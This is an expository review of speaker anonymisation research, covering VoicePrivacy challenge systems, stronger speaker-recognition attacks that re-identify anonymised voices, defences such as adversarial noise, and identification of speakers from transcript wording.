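*Anonymizing Speech* (2023), a thesis on anonymiser design, compares three ways of representing what someone said. The first is a sequence of symbols, such as "b ey s b oh l" for "baseball". It contains no acoustic information about the speaker, but it loses most of the emotion, and a question can sound like a statement. The second records how likely each speech sound is at each moment, which preserves the timing. The third takes vectors from an earlier layer of the transcription model, as B1 does. These vectors work better with noise and unfamiliar accents but contain more information about the speaker.

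Champion and colleagues tried to keep the advantages of such vectors while restricting the information they can carry. Their method, vector quantisation, gives the transcription model a small dictionary of prototype vectors. At each moment, the model replaces its vector h with the closest prototype, the e that minimises ‖h − e‖². With 48 prototypes, each choice can carry at most log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits. Because the model must still predict the speech sounds, training encourages it to use this small capacity for them rather than for the voice.

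The table shows their results on VCTK, a collection of English recordings, using a transcription model built on wav2vec 2.0. They converted every speaker's voice to the same target voice, and the attacker had trained on speech converted in the same way.

| Speech | EER | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Converted, no quantisation | 12.1% | 7.8% |
| Converted, 48 prototypes | 28.0% | 10.0% |
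| Converted, 48 prototypes and noise added to the pitch | 40.8% | 10.3% |

Quantisation more than doubled the EER, and adding noise to the pitch raised it by another 13 points, so pitch also carries information about the speaker's identity. The word error rate was lower than for the original speech because conversion made the voices more uniform and the transcription model had trained on converted speech. But Champion and colleagues warn that noisy pitch makes speech less natural and harder for people to understand.

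Protection was weaker on LibriSpeech, where the full method reached an EER of only 23.4%. Champion and colleagues note that each LibriSpeech reader recorded long stretches of an audiobook, so one person's recordings vary little. A recogniser can use this consistency even when the timbre of the voice has changed.

Shrinking the dictionary also increases transcription errors. With a weaker transcription model that didn't use wav2vec 2.0, going from 256 prototypes to 64 raised the EER from 22.9% to 30.0%, but the word error rate rose from 24.1% to 29.1%.

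The 2024 baseline B5 uses quantised word vectors and had an EER of 34.3%, compared with 6.1% for B1. The two systems also differ in their transcription models and in how they represent the new speaker, so quantisation may not explain the whole gain. Team 12's system T12-5 replaced B5's pitch curve with a smoother one and reached an EER of 42.8%.

### Neural audio codecs

A neural audio codec compresses sound into a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a fixed list, and a decoder rebuilds the sound from them. *Speaker anonymization using neural audio codec language models* (2023) introduced a design that the challenge organisers adopted as baseline B4. The system extracts "semantic" tokens, which represent what the speaker said, and joins them in a sequence with codec tokens from a randomly chosen recording of someone else. A language model then continues the sequence with codec tokens for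 the original words in the other person's voice.

B4, which had an EER of 30.3%, discards the original codec tokens, so speaker information can get through only in the semantic tokens. These come from HuBERT, one of the models in which probes could identify speakers. The sequence also has one token per time step, so it can preserve how long the speaker held each sound.

T10-1 and T10-2 use a codec that separates words, speaker and emotion in stages. *NPU-NTU System for Voice Privacy 2024 Challenge* (2024) gives the pseudo-speaker as αs̄ + (1 − α)ŝ, where s̄ is an average of real speakers and ŝ is a random vector. Lowering α from 0.9 to 0.8 gave the random vector more weight, which raised the EER from 36.9% to 40.4% but lowered the emotion-preservation score from 64.5% to 60.8%. Preserving emotion means keeping something of how the person spoke, which may also help to identify them.

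### Transcription followed by synthesis

The most thorough way to remove a voice is to keep only the words. *HLTCOE JHU Submission to the Voice Privacy Challenge 2024* (Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes T8-1, a system that transcribes the recording with Whisper, then uses a speech synthesiser called VITS to read the transcript in one of 904 voices, chosen at random each time. The original pitch, timing and pronunciation can affect the new recording only if they cause Whisper to spell a word differently or get it wrong.

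T8-1 had an EER of 49.5%, almost exactly chance. It is essentially the transcript-only safeguard with a synthetic voice added. If the outside company needed only the words, the clinic could send a transcript instead.

Other systems in this group also pass on some of the speaker's delivery. The baseline B3 keeps the original length of each speech sound and multiplies its pitch and loudness by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Its EER was 27.3%, much lower than T8-1's, and the retained timing and intonation are a likely reason. T30-2 combined the transcript with features derived from pitch and emotion. It scored slightly worse than T8-1 on privacy and on preserving words and emotion, so keeping more of the original doesn't guarantee more useful speech.

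### Random mixing

Li Xinyuan and colleagues also combined their two systems by choosing one at random for each recording. T8-2 preserves emotion but protects identity poorly, and T8-1 does the reverse. Their submission T8-5 used T8-1 for 40% of the recordings and T8-2 for 60%.

T8-5 scored 47.1% for emotion, close to the weighted average of 46% for T8-2 (56.7%) and T8-1 (30.6%). But its EER was 41.3%, far above the weighted average of about 24% for T8-2 (6.9%) and T8-1 (49.5%).

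Li Xinyuan and colleagues had expected a gap like this because research on data poisoning shows that a small amount of bad training data can harm a model disproportionately. The attacker's recogniser trains on T8-5's output, and in 40% of those recordings the voice is unrelated to the speaker. The recogniser therefore learns less from the other 60%, which still contain useful information.

T8-5's protection thus comes partly from making the attacker's training less effective. If T8-5 processed the patient's message, the message would have a 60% chance of receiving only the weak voice conversion. An attacker who trained on T8-2's output alone, and could tell which recordings had received only that conversion, could recognise the speakers in them with an EER of about 7%. When Li Xinyuan and colleagues split the recordings evenly between the two methods, the EER approached 50%, although half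 of the recordings had only the weak protection. They acknowledge that an informed attacker could largely overcome this effect.

### The 2024 results

Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems. According to Tomashenko and colleagues, eight systems had EERs below 10%, not far above the 4.6% for unprotected speech. Fifteen reached at least 30%, and six reached the top category of at least 40%.

The organisers used models trained on ordinary speech to score how well each system preserved words and emotion. They measured word error rate on LibriSpeech and emotion recall on IEMOCAP, a collection of conversations between ten actors. Emotion recall is the share of recordings that a model classified correctly, averaged across neutral, sad, angry and happy speech. Guessing among the four emotions would score 25%.

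| System | Design | EER | Word error rate | Emotion recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected speech | – | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| T8-1 | Transcription and synthesis | 49.5% | 3.75% | 30.6% |
| T30-2 | Transcription and synthesis, with pitch and emotion features | 46.3% | 4.78% | 29.4% |
| T12-5 | Voice conversion, quantised word vectors, smoothed pitch | 42.8% | 4.36% | 37.6% |
| T25-1 (broke a rule) | Voice conversion, quantised word vectors, pseudo-speaker matched for emotion | 42.1% | 4.44% | 49.0% |
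| T8-5 | Random mixing | 41.3% | 3.20% | 47.1% |
| T10-2 (broke a rule) | Neural audio codec | 40.4% | 3.22% | 60.8% |

T10-2 preserved emotion best, but its EER may be too high. The rules required developers to anonymise the attacker's training data with the same random process for each recording as in the test, and T10-2's developers didn't do so. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this can weaken the attacker and exaggerate the protection.

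T25-1 broke a different rule by using an emotion recogniser trained on IEMOCAP, which also supplied the emotion test data. This seems to have made little difference. When its developers substituted a recogniser trained on other data, the EER was 42.8% and emotion recall was 50.1%. The organisers name T12-5 as the second rule-breaker in one passage, but in their list of systems they mark T25-1 and give the reason.

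### What the protection costs

Anonymisation slightly reduces word accuracy. For every thousand words, the scoring model made about 19 mistakes on unprotected speech, 32 on T8-5's output and 38 on T8-1's. Whisper's transcripts of the test recordings already contained about 33 errors per thousand words, so synthesising the speech added few. A phone message with background noise would probably end up with more word errors than an audiobook, whichever system the clinic used.

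The loss of emotion is much larger. Emotion recall is 46 points above chance for unprotected speech, 22 points above for T8-5, and less than six points above for T8-1. T8-5 therefore keeps about half of the detectable emotion, and T8-1 keeps about an eighth. Compared with T8-1, T8-5 has 16.5 points higher emotion recall but 8.2 points lower EER.

The average also hides differences between emotions. With T8-1, the model recognised almost none of the sad recordings as sad. If the clinic wanted the outside company to notice distressed callers, T8-1 would defeat that purpose. T8-5 would help with some callers, but it chooses between its two methods at random, so whether the company could detect a patient's distress would depend partly on chance.

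Identity and emotion are hard to separate because both affect pitch, loudness and timing. Li Xinyuan and colleagues suggest that the speaking habits voice conversion leaves unchanged help to convey emotion and also help to identify the speaker. The trade-off is less severe for some designs than for others. T9, a voice-conversion system that followed the rules, had an EER of 34.5%, a word error rate of 2.4% and emotion recall of 61.0%. It fell short of the top category, but it preserved words and emotion better than any of the four rule-abiding systems that reached it.

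The scoring method may overstate some of the losses. The attacker could retrain on anonymised speech, but the models that scored words and emotion could not. In the 2020 challenge, Tomashenko and colleagues found that retraining the transcription model on anonymised speech reduced its errors, in some cases nearly to the level for original recordings. Retraining an emotion recogniser might also reduce its errors for systems that preserve some of the delivery. It wouldn't help much with T8-1, because the transcript never contained the tone of voice.

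### Dependence on one attacker

All the 2024 EERs come from the same kind of attacker, a recogniser whose design and training settings were fixed by the rules. For each anonymiser, the recogniser was trained only on that anonymiser's output. The evaluation plan by Tomashenko and colleagues warns that a badly trained recogniser can overestimate the EER and give "a false sense of privacy".

The measurement can be unpredictable. T12-6 is T12-5 with random noise added to the smoothed pitch, which should hide the speaker more thoroughly, but its EER was 33.1%, almost ten points lower than T12-5's. A plausible explanation is that the noise changed how well the attacker's recogniser learned, perhaps by making its training data more varied, since noise is unlikely to have put information about the speaker back into the recordings.

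An EER of 41% or 43% therefore describes the error rate of one standard recogniser trained in one prescribed way. The voice may still identify the speaker, and stronger attackers later achieved substantially lower EERs against several of these systems.

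## Attacks on anonymised voices

A poorly trained recogniser can make an anonymiser look safer than it is, as Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation*. Real attackers can choose the best recogniser available, so a measured equal error rate (EER) is at best an upper limit on the protection.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers attacked four leading anonymisers from the 2024 challenge with better speaker recognisers, lowering the anonymisers' equal error rates from just over 40% to between 7% and 25%.

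### Why a weak attacker makes an anonymiser look strong

The attacker in the 2024 challenge had a fixed design and trained on the output of only one anonymiser at a time. According to Tomashenko and colleagues' account of the challenge, it was also constrained because the organisers didn't tune the recogniser's settings and its input was filterbank features, which give the energy in each frequency band over time, instead of richer features from a large pretrained model.

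Arefeen, Miao and colleagues (2026) show in *DAST* how much an attacker's training matters. They trained a speaker recogniser on more than a million ordinary recordings and tested it on seven anonymisers. On six of them, its equal error rate (EER) was between 43% and 50%, which would suggest excellent privacy. After further training on disguised speech, the same network had EERs of 14–26% on the same test recordings from those six.

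An attacker can do far better than the official one even with a similar recogniser. The attacker in *VoxATtack* (2025) is also built around an ECAPA-TDNN network, but its EER, averaged over the development and test recordings, was 4.5 points lower on the anonymiser B3 and 14.1 points lower on T12-5. *VoxATtack* attributes the improvement to careful tuning, but its recogniser had also trained on ordinary celebrity interviews beforehand, and it adjusted most scores by comparing each recording with others from the training set. Those differences probably account for some of the gain.

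### The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge

In October 2024 the VoicePrivacy organisers invited teams to attack anonymisers instead of building them. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) explains that real attackers can use any clue or resource they find, whereas the earlier challenges often set the method of attack in advance.

Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) report the results in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*. The organisers chose seven targets: the baselines B3, B4 and B5, and four submitted systems with EERs of at least 40%. Participants received the anonymised trial utterances, original and anonymised versions of the enrolment utterances and training data, a description of each anonymiser, and its software where available. Forty-one teams registered and 11 submitted results.

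The best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25–44% of its original value. The table gives the results that *VoxATtack* and Arefeen and colleagues list for the test recordings.

| Anonymiser | 2024 attacker | Best attacker in the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| B3 (transcription and synthesis, original timing) | 27.3% | 20.5% |
| B4 (neural audio codec) | 30.3% | 19.6% |
| B5 (quantised word vectors) | 34.3% | 25.5% |
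| T8-5 (random mixing) | 41.3% | 24.9% |
| T10-2 (neural audio codec) | 40.4% | 22.5% |
| T12-5 (B5 with smoothed pitch) | 42.8% | 25.6% |
| T25-1 (quantised word vectors, matched emotion) | 42.1% | 27.8% |

Team A.20 had the best attacker on every anonymiser except T8-5. It started with ResNet34, a trained speaker recogniser from the WeSpeaker toolkit, and adapted it to each anonymiser's output with LoRA. This method keeps a layer's original weights W fixed and learns a small correction BA, so the layer uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few adjustable numbers. The anonymised training data contained speech from only 921 people, so retraining every weight could easily have made the network worse at recognising anyone else. According to *VoxATtack*, the team also added features from WavLM, the self-supervised model whose best layer identified speakers almost perfectly in Chiu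 and colleagues' probing study.

Team A.5 won on T8-5 with an ECAPA-TDNN trained on a mixture of original and anonymised speech. The team scored similarity with PLDA instead of cosine similarity. Cosine similarity weights every direction in the embedding equally, while PLDA learns which directions vary between people and which vary between recordings of the same person.

#### How far the error rates fell

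The organisers' summaries of these results conflict. In their 2025 paper, they reported that the best anonymisers still had EERs above 25%. In the discussion of their 2026 account of the 2024 challenge, they wrote that EERs fell but stayed at or above 20%. In the conclusions of the same account, they wrote that the top four systems' EERs fell below 20%.

The results in the table support the discussion. The four top systems had equal error rates (EERs) between 22.5% and 27.8%, so the statement in the conclusions is wrong for this challenge. Only B4, a baseline, had an EER below 20%. The earlier paper's figure of 25% is correct for T12-5, T25-1 and B5, but not for T8-5 or T10-2.

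The attacks also changed which design choices seemed to help. Smoothing B5's pitch curve, which produced T12-5, had raised the EER by more than eight points against the 2024 recogniser, but the two systems had almost identical EERs against the best challenge attacker.

Random mixing also lost its advantage. In 2024, the equal error rate (EER) of T8-5 was far above the weighted average of about 24% for its two methods, but team A.5's attacker lowered it to 24.9%. Attackers can still learn little from the voice in recordings that T8-5 resynthesises from a transcript, which may be why T8-5 has resisted later attacks better than the other six systems.

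### Training attackers on other disguises

After the challenge, researchers found that attackers could learn from speech disguised by systems other than their target. In *VoxATtack*, a single attacker trained on all seven anonymisers did about as well on most of them as separate attackers each trained on one. Adding speech disguised by B4 to the training data for an attack on T10-2 lowered the average EER by 8.4 points to 20.6%. Both anonymisers use neural audio codecs, which may explain part of the gain.

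Another way to get more from the available data is to cut anonymised training recordings into words and reorder them, as Arefeen, Miao and colleagues (2025) did in *SegReConcat*.

*DAST* goes further by training on speech that nobody had disguised for privacy at all. Arefeen and colleagues reasoned that voice conversion and anonymisation both replace a voice while keeping the words, so a recogniser that can see through many voice converters should cope with an unfamiliar anonymiser. They trained it in three stages:

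1. The recogniser learns to tell people apart from over a million ordinary recordings of 5,944 speakers.
2. It learns to recognise speakers after voice conversion, using 2.6 million recordings, or about 9,000 hours. Eight voice converters produced these from the speech of 1,172 people.
3. It trains on the target anonymiser's output.

The network has two inputs, the filterbank features that the 2024 attacker used and features from WavLM. Each passes through its own encoder, and the network multiplies the two results element by element before computing the speaker embedding. The first column of the table shows results for the 2024 attacker, and the other three show results for this network trained in different ways.

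| Anonymiser | 2024 attacker | Stage 3 only | Stages 1 and 2 only | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 19.7% | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 16.7% | 18.1% | 13.8% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 22.8% | 27.3% | 19.2% |
| T8-5 | 41.3% | 27.2% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| T10-2 | 40.4% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| T12-5 | 42.8% | 25.2% | 27.8% | 18.9% |
| T25-1 | 42.1% | 26.4% | 29.9% | 20.8% |

Better features account for much of the improvement. On T12-5, replacing the filterbank features with WavLM features lowered the EER from 42.8% to 25.6% without any extra training data. Combining the two made little further difference on that system, but the first two training stages lowered the EER by another six percentage points.

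In the "stages 1 and 2 only" column, the attacker did not train on the anonymiser's output, yet it did better than the 2024 attacker on all seven systems. Preventing such training may therefore not be enough to protect speakers. The attacker still had to run the enrolment utterances through the anonymiser.

The most striking case is T10-2, which seemed to offer the best balance of privacy and emotion in 2024 but gave little protection against this attack. The attack reached an EER of 8.3% without using T10-2's training data, while an attacker trained only on that data had an EER of 24.7%. Arefeen and colleagues suggest that some of the voice converters in stage 2 resemble T10-2. Another likely reason is that T10-2's training data didn't match its test recordings, which broke the 2024 rules. *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference* (2024),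 the paper on team A.5's method, also cites a mismatch to explain why that method couldn't be used on T10-2.

An attacker also needs fairly little of the target anonymiser's output. With 10% of the stage 3 recordings (about 10,400), the EERs ranged from 6.7% to 26.6%. These were lower than the EERs of the challenge's overall winner on every anonymiser except T8-5, where the two were almost equal.

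*VoxATtack* reports an EER of 24.5% on T8-5, lower than the 25.9% that Arefeen and colleagues report for their full attacker in *DAST*. They say their attacker has the lowest EER on all seven anonymisers, but their comparison lists the *VoxATtack* results for the four submitted systems in the wrong columns, which gives *VoxATtack* 28.7% on T8-5. Part of the *VoxATtack* advantage on T8-5 comes from using the speaker's words as well as the sound.

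### The 2026 protocol

The VoicePrivacy organisers made a version of the staged attacker the official test for their 2026 challenge, as Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues describe in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*. The attacker combines WavLM and filterbank features. It trains on the same 9,000 hours of voice-converted speech as the *DAST* attacker, then on the output of the anonymiser under test. Unlike the *DAST* attacker, it skips the stage with ordinary recordings and updates WavLM's weights during the voice-conversion stage.

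The plan reports EERs for four baselines that were also evaluated in 2024. In *LiveAnon*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the same baselines and a new anonymiser of their own through the 2026 evaluation.

| Anonymiser | 2024 attacker | 2026 attacker, organisers' run | 2026 attacker, Kim and colleagues' run |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 (shifted formants) | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| B3 | 27.3% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
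| B4 | 30.3% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 21.3% | 18.6% |
| LiveAnon | 32.3% | – | 18.0% |

The EER of B4 fell by more than half, and B3 now protects speakers slightly better than B4 does. B2 already offered no protection. The two 2026 columns differ by up to 2.7 points for the same anonymiser, so a gap of one or two points between systems may not reflect a real difference.

Suppose the clinic uses B4 to disguise an anonymous message from one of its 4,000 patients, and an attacker tries to identify her by comparing the message with one enrolment recording of each patient. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches occur at the same rate, the 2024 attacker would have a 70% chance of keeping her on the list of suspects, along with about 1,200 other patients. The 2026 attacker would have an 86% chance of keeping her on a list with about 570 others.

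Another change to the protocol could lower EERs. The organisers tested women and men separately in 2024, but in 2026 they also pair women with men, because a real attacker doesn't know whether the anonymiser changed the speaker's apparent sex. If any trace of the speaker's sex survives, the two voices in such a pair are easier to tell apart.

The stronger attacker, rather than this change, explains most of the drop. Arefeen and colleagues used the 2024 pairs, which never match a woman with a man. With a similar attacker, they got EERs of 15.7%, 13.8% and 19.2% on B3, B4 and B5, slightly lower than the organisers' 2026 figures.

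The 2026 challenge keeps the four privacy categories from 2024, which start at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Baselines B4 and B5 both passed 30% in 2024. No English baseline passes 30% now, and only B5 passes 20%. Teams had until 30 June 2026 to submit results for a workshop held with the Interspeech conference in Sydney.

### Timing, rhythm and accent

Replacing a voice's timbre leaves many of the speaker's habits in place. People differ in how long they hold a vowel, where they pause, how quickly they speak and which words they stress. An anonymiser that copies the length of each sound from the original recording also copies these habits.

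Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, built attack systems that represent a speaker by the durations of sounds in context, since the length of a sound depends partly on the sounds around it. In their account of the 2024 challenge, Tomashenko and colleagues cite this paper among several studies showing that timing and other cues besides timbre can reveal a speaker's identity after anonymisation.

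Two multilingual baselines in the 2026 plan differ only in whether they use the length, pitch and loudness of the original sounds, so comparing them gives an estimate of how much these cues matter. Both BM2 and BM3 transcribe a recording with Whisper and synthesise new speech in an artificial voice. BM2 keeps the original length of each sound and uses altered versions of the original pitch and loudness. BM3 estimates all three from the transcript instead. The organisers tested both on audiobook recordings, with an attacker trained separately for each language.

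| Language | BM2 (original timing, altered pitch and loudness) | BM3 (all estimated from the transcript) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 16.6% | 46.5% |
| Spanish | 10.0% | 45.7% |
| German | 12.1% | 47.3% |
| English | 8.5% | 22.7% |
| Average | 11.8% | 40.5% |

Discarding the original timing, pitch and loudness more than tripled the average EER. BM2 alters the pitch and loudness but not the lengths of the sounds, so timing probably accounts for much of the difference. However, the comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

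BM3 protects English speakers much less than the others, and the plan doesn't explain why. Since BM3 generates its speech from a transcript, the remaining clues to identity may be mostly in what the readers said. Pretraining on English speech may also have made the attacker better at using those clues. Basing an anonymiser on transcription doesn't guarantee the EER near 50% that T8-1 had against the 2024 attacker.

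Passing on the original timing also did little to preserve emotion. The emotion recogniser's recall was 78.9% on the original recordings, 29.0% on BM2's output and 24.8% on BM3's, where guessing would score 25%. BM2 therefore lost most of the privacy by passing on the timing, while its emotion recall was only about four points higher than BM3's.

Accent can survive in a similar way, and *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) identifies it as a source of leakage. An anonymiser has to preserve the sounds of the words. If it represents them precisely enough to distinguish a Glasgow vowel from a London one, a Glasgow speaker's new voice will still have a Glasgow accent. Reducing each word to its spelling removes the accent, provided the transcription model transcribes the speech correctly.

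The VoicePrivacy tests probably understate the risk that an attacker could use accent to identify an anonymised speaker. Tomashenko and colleagues note that the recordings contain very little heavily accented speech. A woman with a Glasgow accent who calls a clinic in Cornwall would stand out more than the speakers in these tests.

These habits also become easier to detect as an attacker collects more speech. In the usual test, the attacker has several enrolment utterances but only one anonymised trial utterance at a time. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026) combines several anonymised utterances from the same person, and uses rhythm, intonation and the speaker's words as well as the sound of the voice. It concludes that tests on single utterances with audio alone may overestimate protection. A test on one message may therefore overestimate how well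 a patient who rings the clinic every week is protected, if the attacker can tell that the messages come from the same caller.

### Defences published in 2026

#### Anonymisers tested against the new attacker

Developers have begun to test new anonymisers under the 2026 protocol, including LiveAnon, which Kim and colleagues present in *Listen to the Features* (2026). LiveAnon is meant for live conversations. It extracts features from a transcription model and uses a codec language model to continue a three-second sample of another person's voice with the caller's words. It adds a delay of only about half a second, so a clinic could in principle use it during a phone call.

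In the 2024 evaluation, LiveAnon had an EER of 32.3%, much better than the 14.6–21.8% of earlier live systems. Under the 2026 protocol, its EER fell to 18.0%. Even the protocol's lazy-informed attacker, which doesn't train on the anonymiser's output, had a lower EER (26.1%) than the 2024 attacker, which did train on it.

The features LiveAnon takes from the transcription model are one likely source of the leak. A linear probe used these features to identify the speaker among 40 people 28.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Kim and colleagues chose the features because they preserve emotion, and LiveAnon's emotion recall of 44.1% is higher than the 38.5% they measured for B5. The two systems protect privacy about equally, so LiveAnon's advantages are in preserving emotion and in speed.

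Kim and colleagues used the same target voice for every recording. They haven't tested varied target voices, or how easily someone could link several recordings of one person.

#### Disrupting the attacker's reference recordings

To identify an anonymised speaker, an attacker needs enrolment recordings of a known person, such as videos the person has posted online, and runs them through the anonymiser so that they match the disguised trial utterances. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding faint noise to such recordings before they are posted. People can still recognise the speaker, but when an attacker anonymises the recordings, the output is mostly unintelligible.

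The method exploits the step in B4 and B5 that replaces each moment of speech with an entry from a fixed list. It adds noise δ to a recording u, chosen to change as many of these entries as possible. The number of changed entries is always a whole number, so it gives an optimiser no useful gradient. Panariello and colleagues instead maximise the average distance |h_t − h_t^δ|, where h_t is the anonymiser's internal vector at time t for the original recording and h_t^δ is the vector after adding the noise. This works because a vector that moves far enough ends up closer to a different entry. The program stops when 95% of the entries have changed or after 700 rounds, and a limit ε keeps the noise small.

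The table shows EERs against the 2026 attacker, along with the word error rate of a transcription model on the protected recordings before anonymisation.

| Limit on the noise (ε) | B4: EER | B4: word error rate | B5: EER | B5: word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise added | 14.3% | 1.9% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 20.0% | 2.1% | 26.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 44.5% | 7.0% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
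| No limit | 45.1% | 29.6% | 46.6% | 2.6% |

For B5, noise at ε = 0.3 brings the EER close to 50%, with less than a thousandth of the power of the speech. For B4, the headline improvement in EER from 14% to 45% uses noise without a limit, which makes a transcription model get more than a quarter of the words wrong. A limit of 0.3 gives almost the same EER and reduces the share of wrong words to 7%, although that would still be a nuisance for automatic captions.

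This defence targets the anonymiser, so unlike most defences, it doesn't depend on which recogniser the attacker uses. Panariello and colleagues report that in their tests the added protection persisted even when attackers knew about the noise and tried to remove it, either by adding random noise of their own or by using a generative model to clean the recording.

The defence deliberately weakens the attacker's recogniser. Some 2024 anonymisers had done this by accident, which made them look stronger than they were. The defence leaves the anonymised message unchanged, so an attacker with clean recordings of Mrs Murray would still have an EER of 14.3% against B4. She would have to protect every recording that might reach an attacker, and she can't do that for an old voicemail on someone else's phone.

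She would also have to know which anonymiser the clinic will use, because the program computes the noise from that anonymiser's internal vectors. An attacker might avoid the noise by training a recogniser to compare ordinary recordings directly with anonymised ones, without running her videos through the anonymiser. The two scenarios that Panariello and colleagues set out don't include this case.

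## Identification from words alone

Even a perfect voice anonymiser leaves the speaker's words unchanged. Suppose a patient's message says she can't come on Thursday because the Arran ferry is cancelled and the school orchestra needs her back by four. Someone who knows the island could probably name her from a transcript. When a message lacks such details, its subject, vocabulary and habitual phrases ("to be honest", "or whatever") can still link it to other things the speaker has said.

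How well these clues identify someone depends mainly on how much text the attacker has. A single spontaneous sentence reveals very little about a person's style. Fifteen sentences are noticeably more useful, and a long history of forum posts can be enough for a language model to pick one person out of tens of thousands.

### A speaker recogniser that receives no sound

In *You Are What You Say*, Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues (2025) began by calculating the 2024 voice attacker's equal error rate (EER) separately for each speaker after anonymisation by B3, B4 and B5. Two audiobook readers had EERs below 20% with all three anonymisers, although these work in very different ways. The researchers found that both readers' texts had unusual subjects and kept repeating certain words.

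The researchers then built a recogniser that works only on text. It uses BERT, an early language model, to convert the transcript of each utterance into a vector of 192 numbers. They trained it to tell apart the readers in the challenge's training data, then tested it on new people by comparing their vectors using cosine similarity, as the voice-based attacker does. They used LibriSpeech's own transcripts because an ideal anonymiser would preserve those words exactly.

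The mean equal error rate (EER) was 35%. One reader's EER was 1.6%, and the EER was below 20% for 4 of the 29 enrolled people in the development recordings and 6 of the 29 in the test recordings. An analysis found that the words driving the decisions included "church", "Vatican" and "heretics" for the reader who was easiest to identify, and "meat", "salad" and "casserole" for another. The method failed on a third reader, with an EER of 50.1%, because military terms appeared in only some of that person's utterances.

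The official 2024 attacker had equal error rates of 40–43% on the four submissions chosen for the attacker challenge, using the full anonymised recordings. An attacker using only the transcripts would probably have had lower error rates.

### What the voice-based attacker left unused

T8-1, the anonymiser that reads a transcript in a new voice, had an equal error rate (EER) of 49.5% in 2024. Gaznepoglu and colleagues did not test their attack on it, but T8-1 preserved nearly all the original words, so the attack should reach an EER not far above 35% on the same speech.

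Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker they supplied doesn't exploit similarities in what people say. It learned only from sound, so its training didn't teach it that "casserole" and "salad" are related. BERT had already learned such associations from large amounts of text. When Gaznepoglu and colleagues tried to train the same network without that pretraining, it failed to converge.

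A large enough recogniser that works from sound can also pick up identifying information from the words. Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, tested an anonymiser of the same type as T8-1. The challenge's attacker had an EER of 48.2% on it, and a version of the same recogniser with twice as many channels had 34.8%. To check that the words were responsible, the researchers replaced the audio with a sequence of speech sounds, without pitch, timbre or timing, and the EER was 32.3%. The near-perfect score for T8-1 therefore depended partly on the attacker being small.

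### Audiobooks and ordinary talk

A serious reservation about all these figures is that LibriSpeech readers usually read from different books, so an attacker who links two passages may have recognised the book and learned nothing about the person. Gaznepoglu and colleagues accept this, trace the revealing keywords to the way LibriSpeech was compiled, and call for new test data.

The speaker that Franzreb and colleagues' recogniser identified most easily was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, published in 1899. The same reader had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.1% in the BERT attack. If someone else had recorded the next chapter, both methods might well have identified the two readers as the same person.

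To see how spontaneous speech would affect their results, Franzreb and colleagues repeated their tests on EdAcc, a collection of conversations between people with many English accents. The table shows EERs for recognisers trained on LibriSpeech.

| What the attacker received | LibriSpeech | EdAcc |
|---|---|---|
| Resynthesised speech | 34.8% | 45.9% |
| Sequence of speech sounds from the resynthesised speech | 32.3% | 48.5% |
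| Sequence of speech sounds from the original speech | 30.4% | 42.1% |

Most of the leak disappears in conversational speech. Part of the difference may come from a lack of such speech in the attacker's training data, since adding some EdAcc recordings lowered its error rate from 45.9% to 43.3%, which is still close to chance. For a single spontaneous utterance, T8-1's 49.5% is therefore a better guide to the risk than the 35% from audiobooks.

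Vocabulary can also reveal a speaker's group without identifying the speaker. Speakers with Irish, American or Jamaican accents were somewhat easier to distinguish from speakers with other accents (equal error rates around 42%) than from speakers with the same accent (above 47%). Franzreb and colleagues suggest that each group shares a distinctive vocabulary.

### Many utterances from one person

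The EdAcc test matched one utterance at a time, but a phone call or meeting contains dozens. In *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?*, Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith (2023) used transcripts, made by people, of ten-minute phone calls between strangers on assigned topics. They removed the first five utterances of each transcript because speakers often introduced themselves by name.

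LUAR, the best-known model tested, had learned to recognise authors from Reddit comments by a million people. Its AUC measures how reliably it rated same-speaker pairs as more similar than different-speaker pairs, with 0.5 as chance. Without any control for topic, the AUC was 0.80. It fell to 0.71 when same-speaker pairs came from calls about different topics and different-speaker pairs came from calls about the same topic. It was 0.55 when different-speaker pairs came from the same call. Much of LUAR's apparent ability to recognise a speaker's style therefore came from recognising the topic.

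Further training on call transcripts raised the AUC to 0.87 and 0.89 in the two harder tests, but those gains may not fully carry over to other data. Another model reached 0.94 in the hardest test, and the researchers suspect it had learned that shared nouns meant different speakers, which was true only because of how they had built the pairs. More text helped every model, with most of the benefit coming in the first 75 utterances.

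Transcription errors offer little protection. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared the human transcripts with those from five automatic systems that got 14–32% of the words wrong. On the test with different topics, LUAR's AUC was between 0.67 and 0.74 on the automatic transcripts and 0.71 on the human ones. Some errors may even make speakers easier to identify, because a system that spells an unusual pronunciation phonetically preserves a trace of the speaker's accent.

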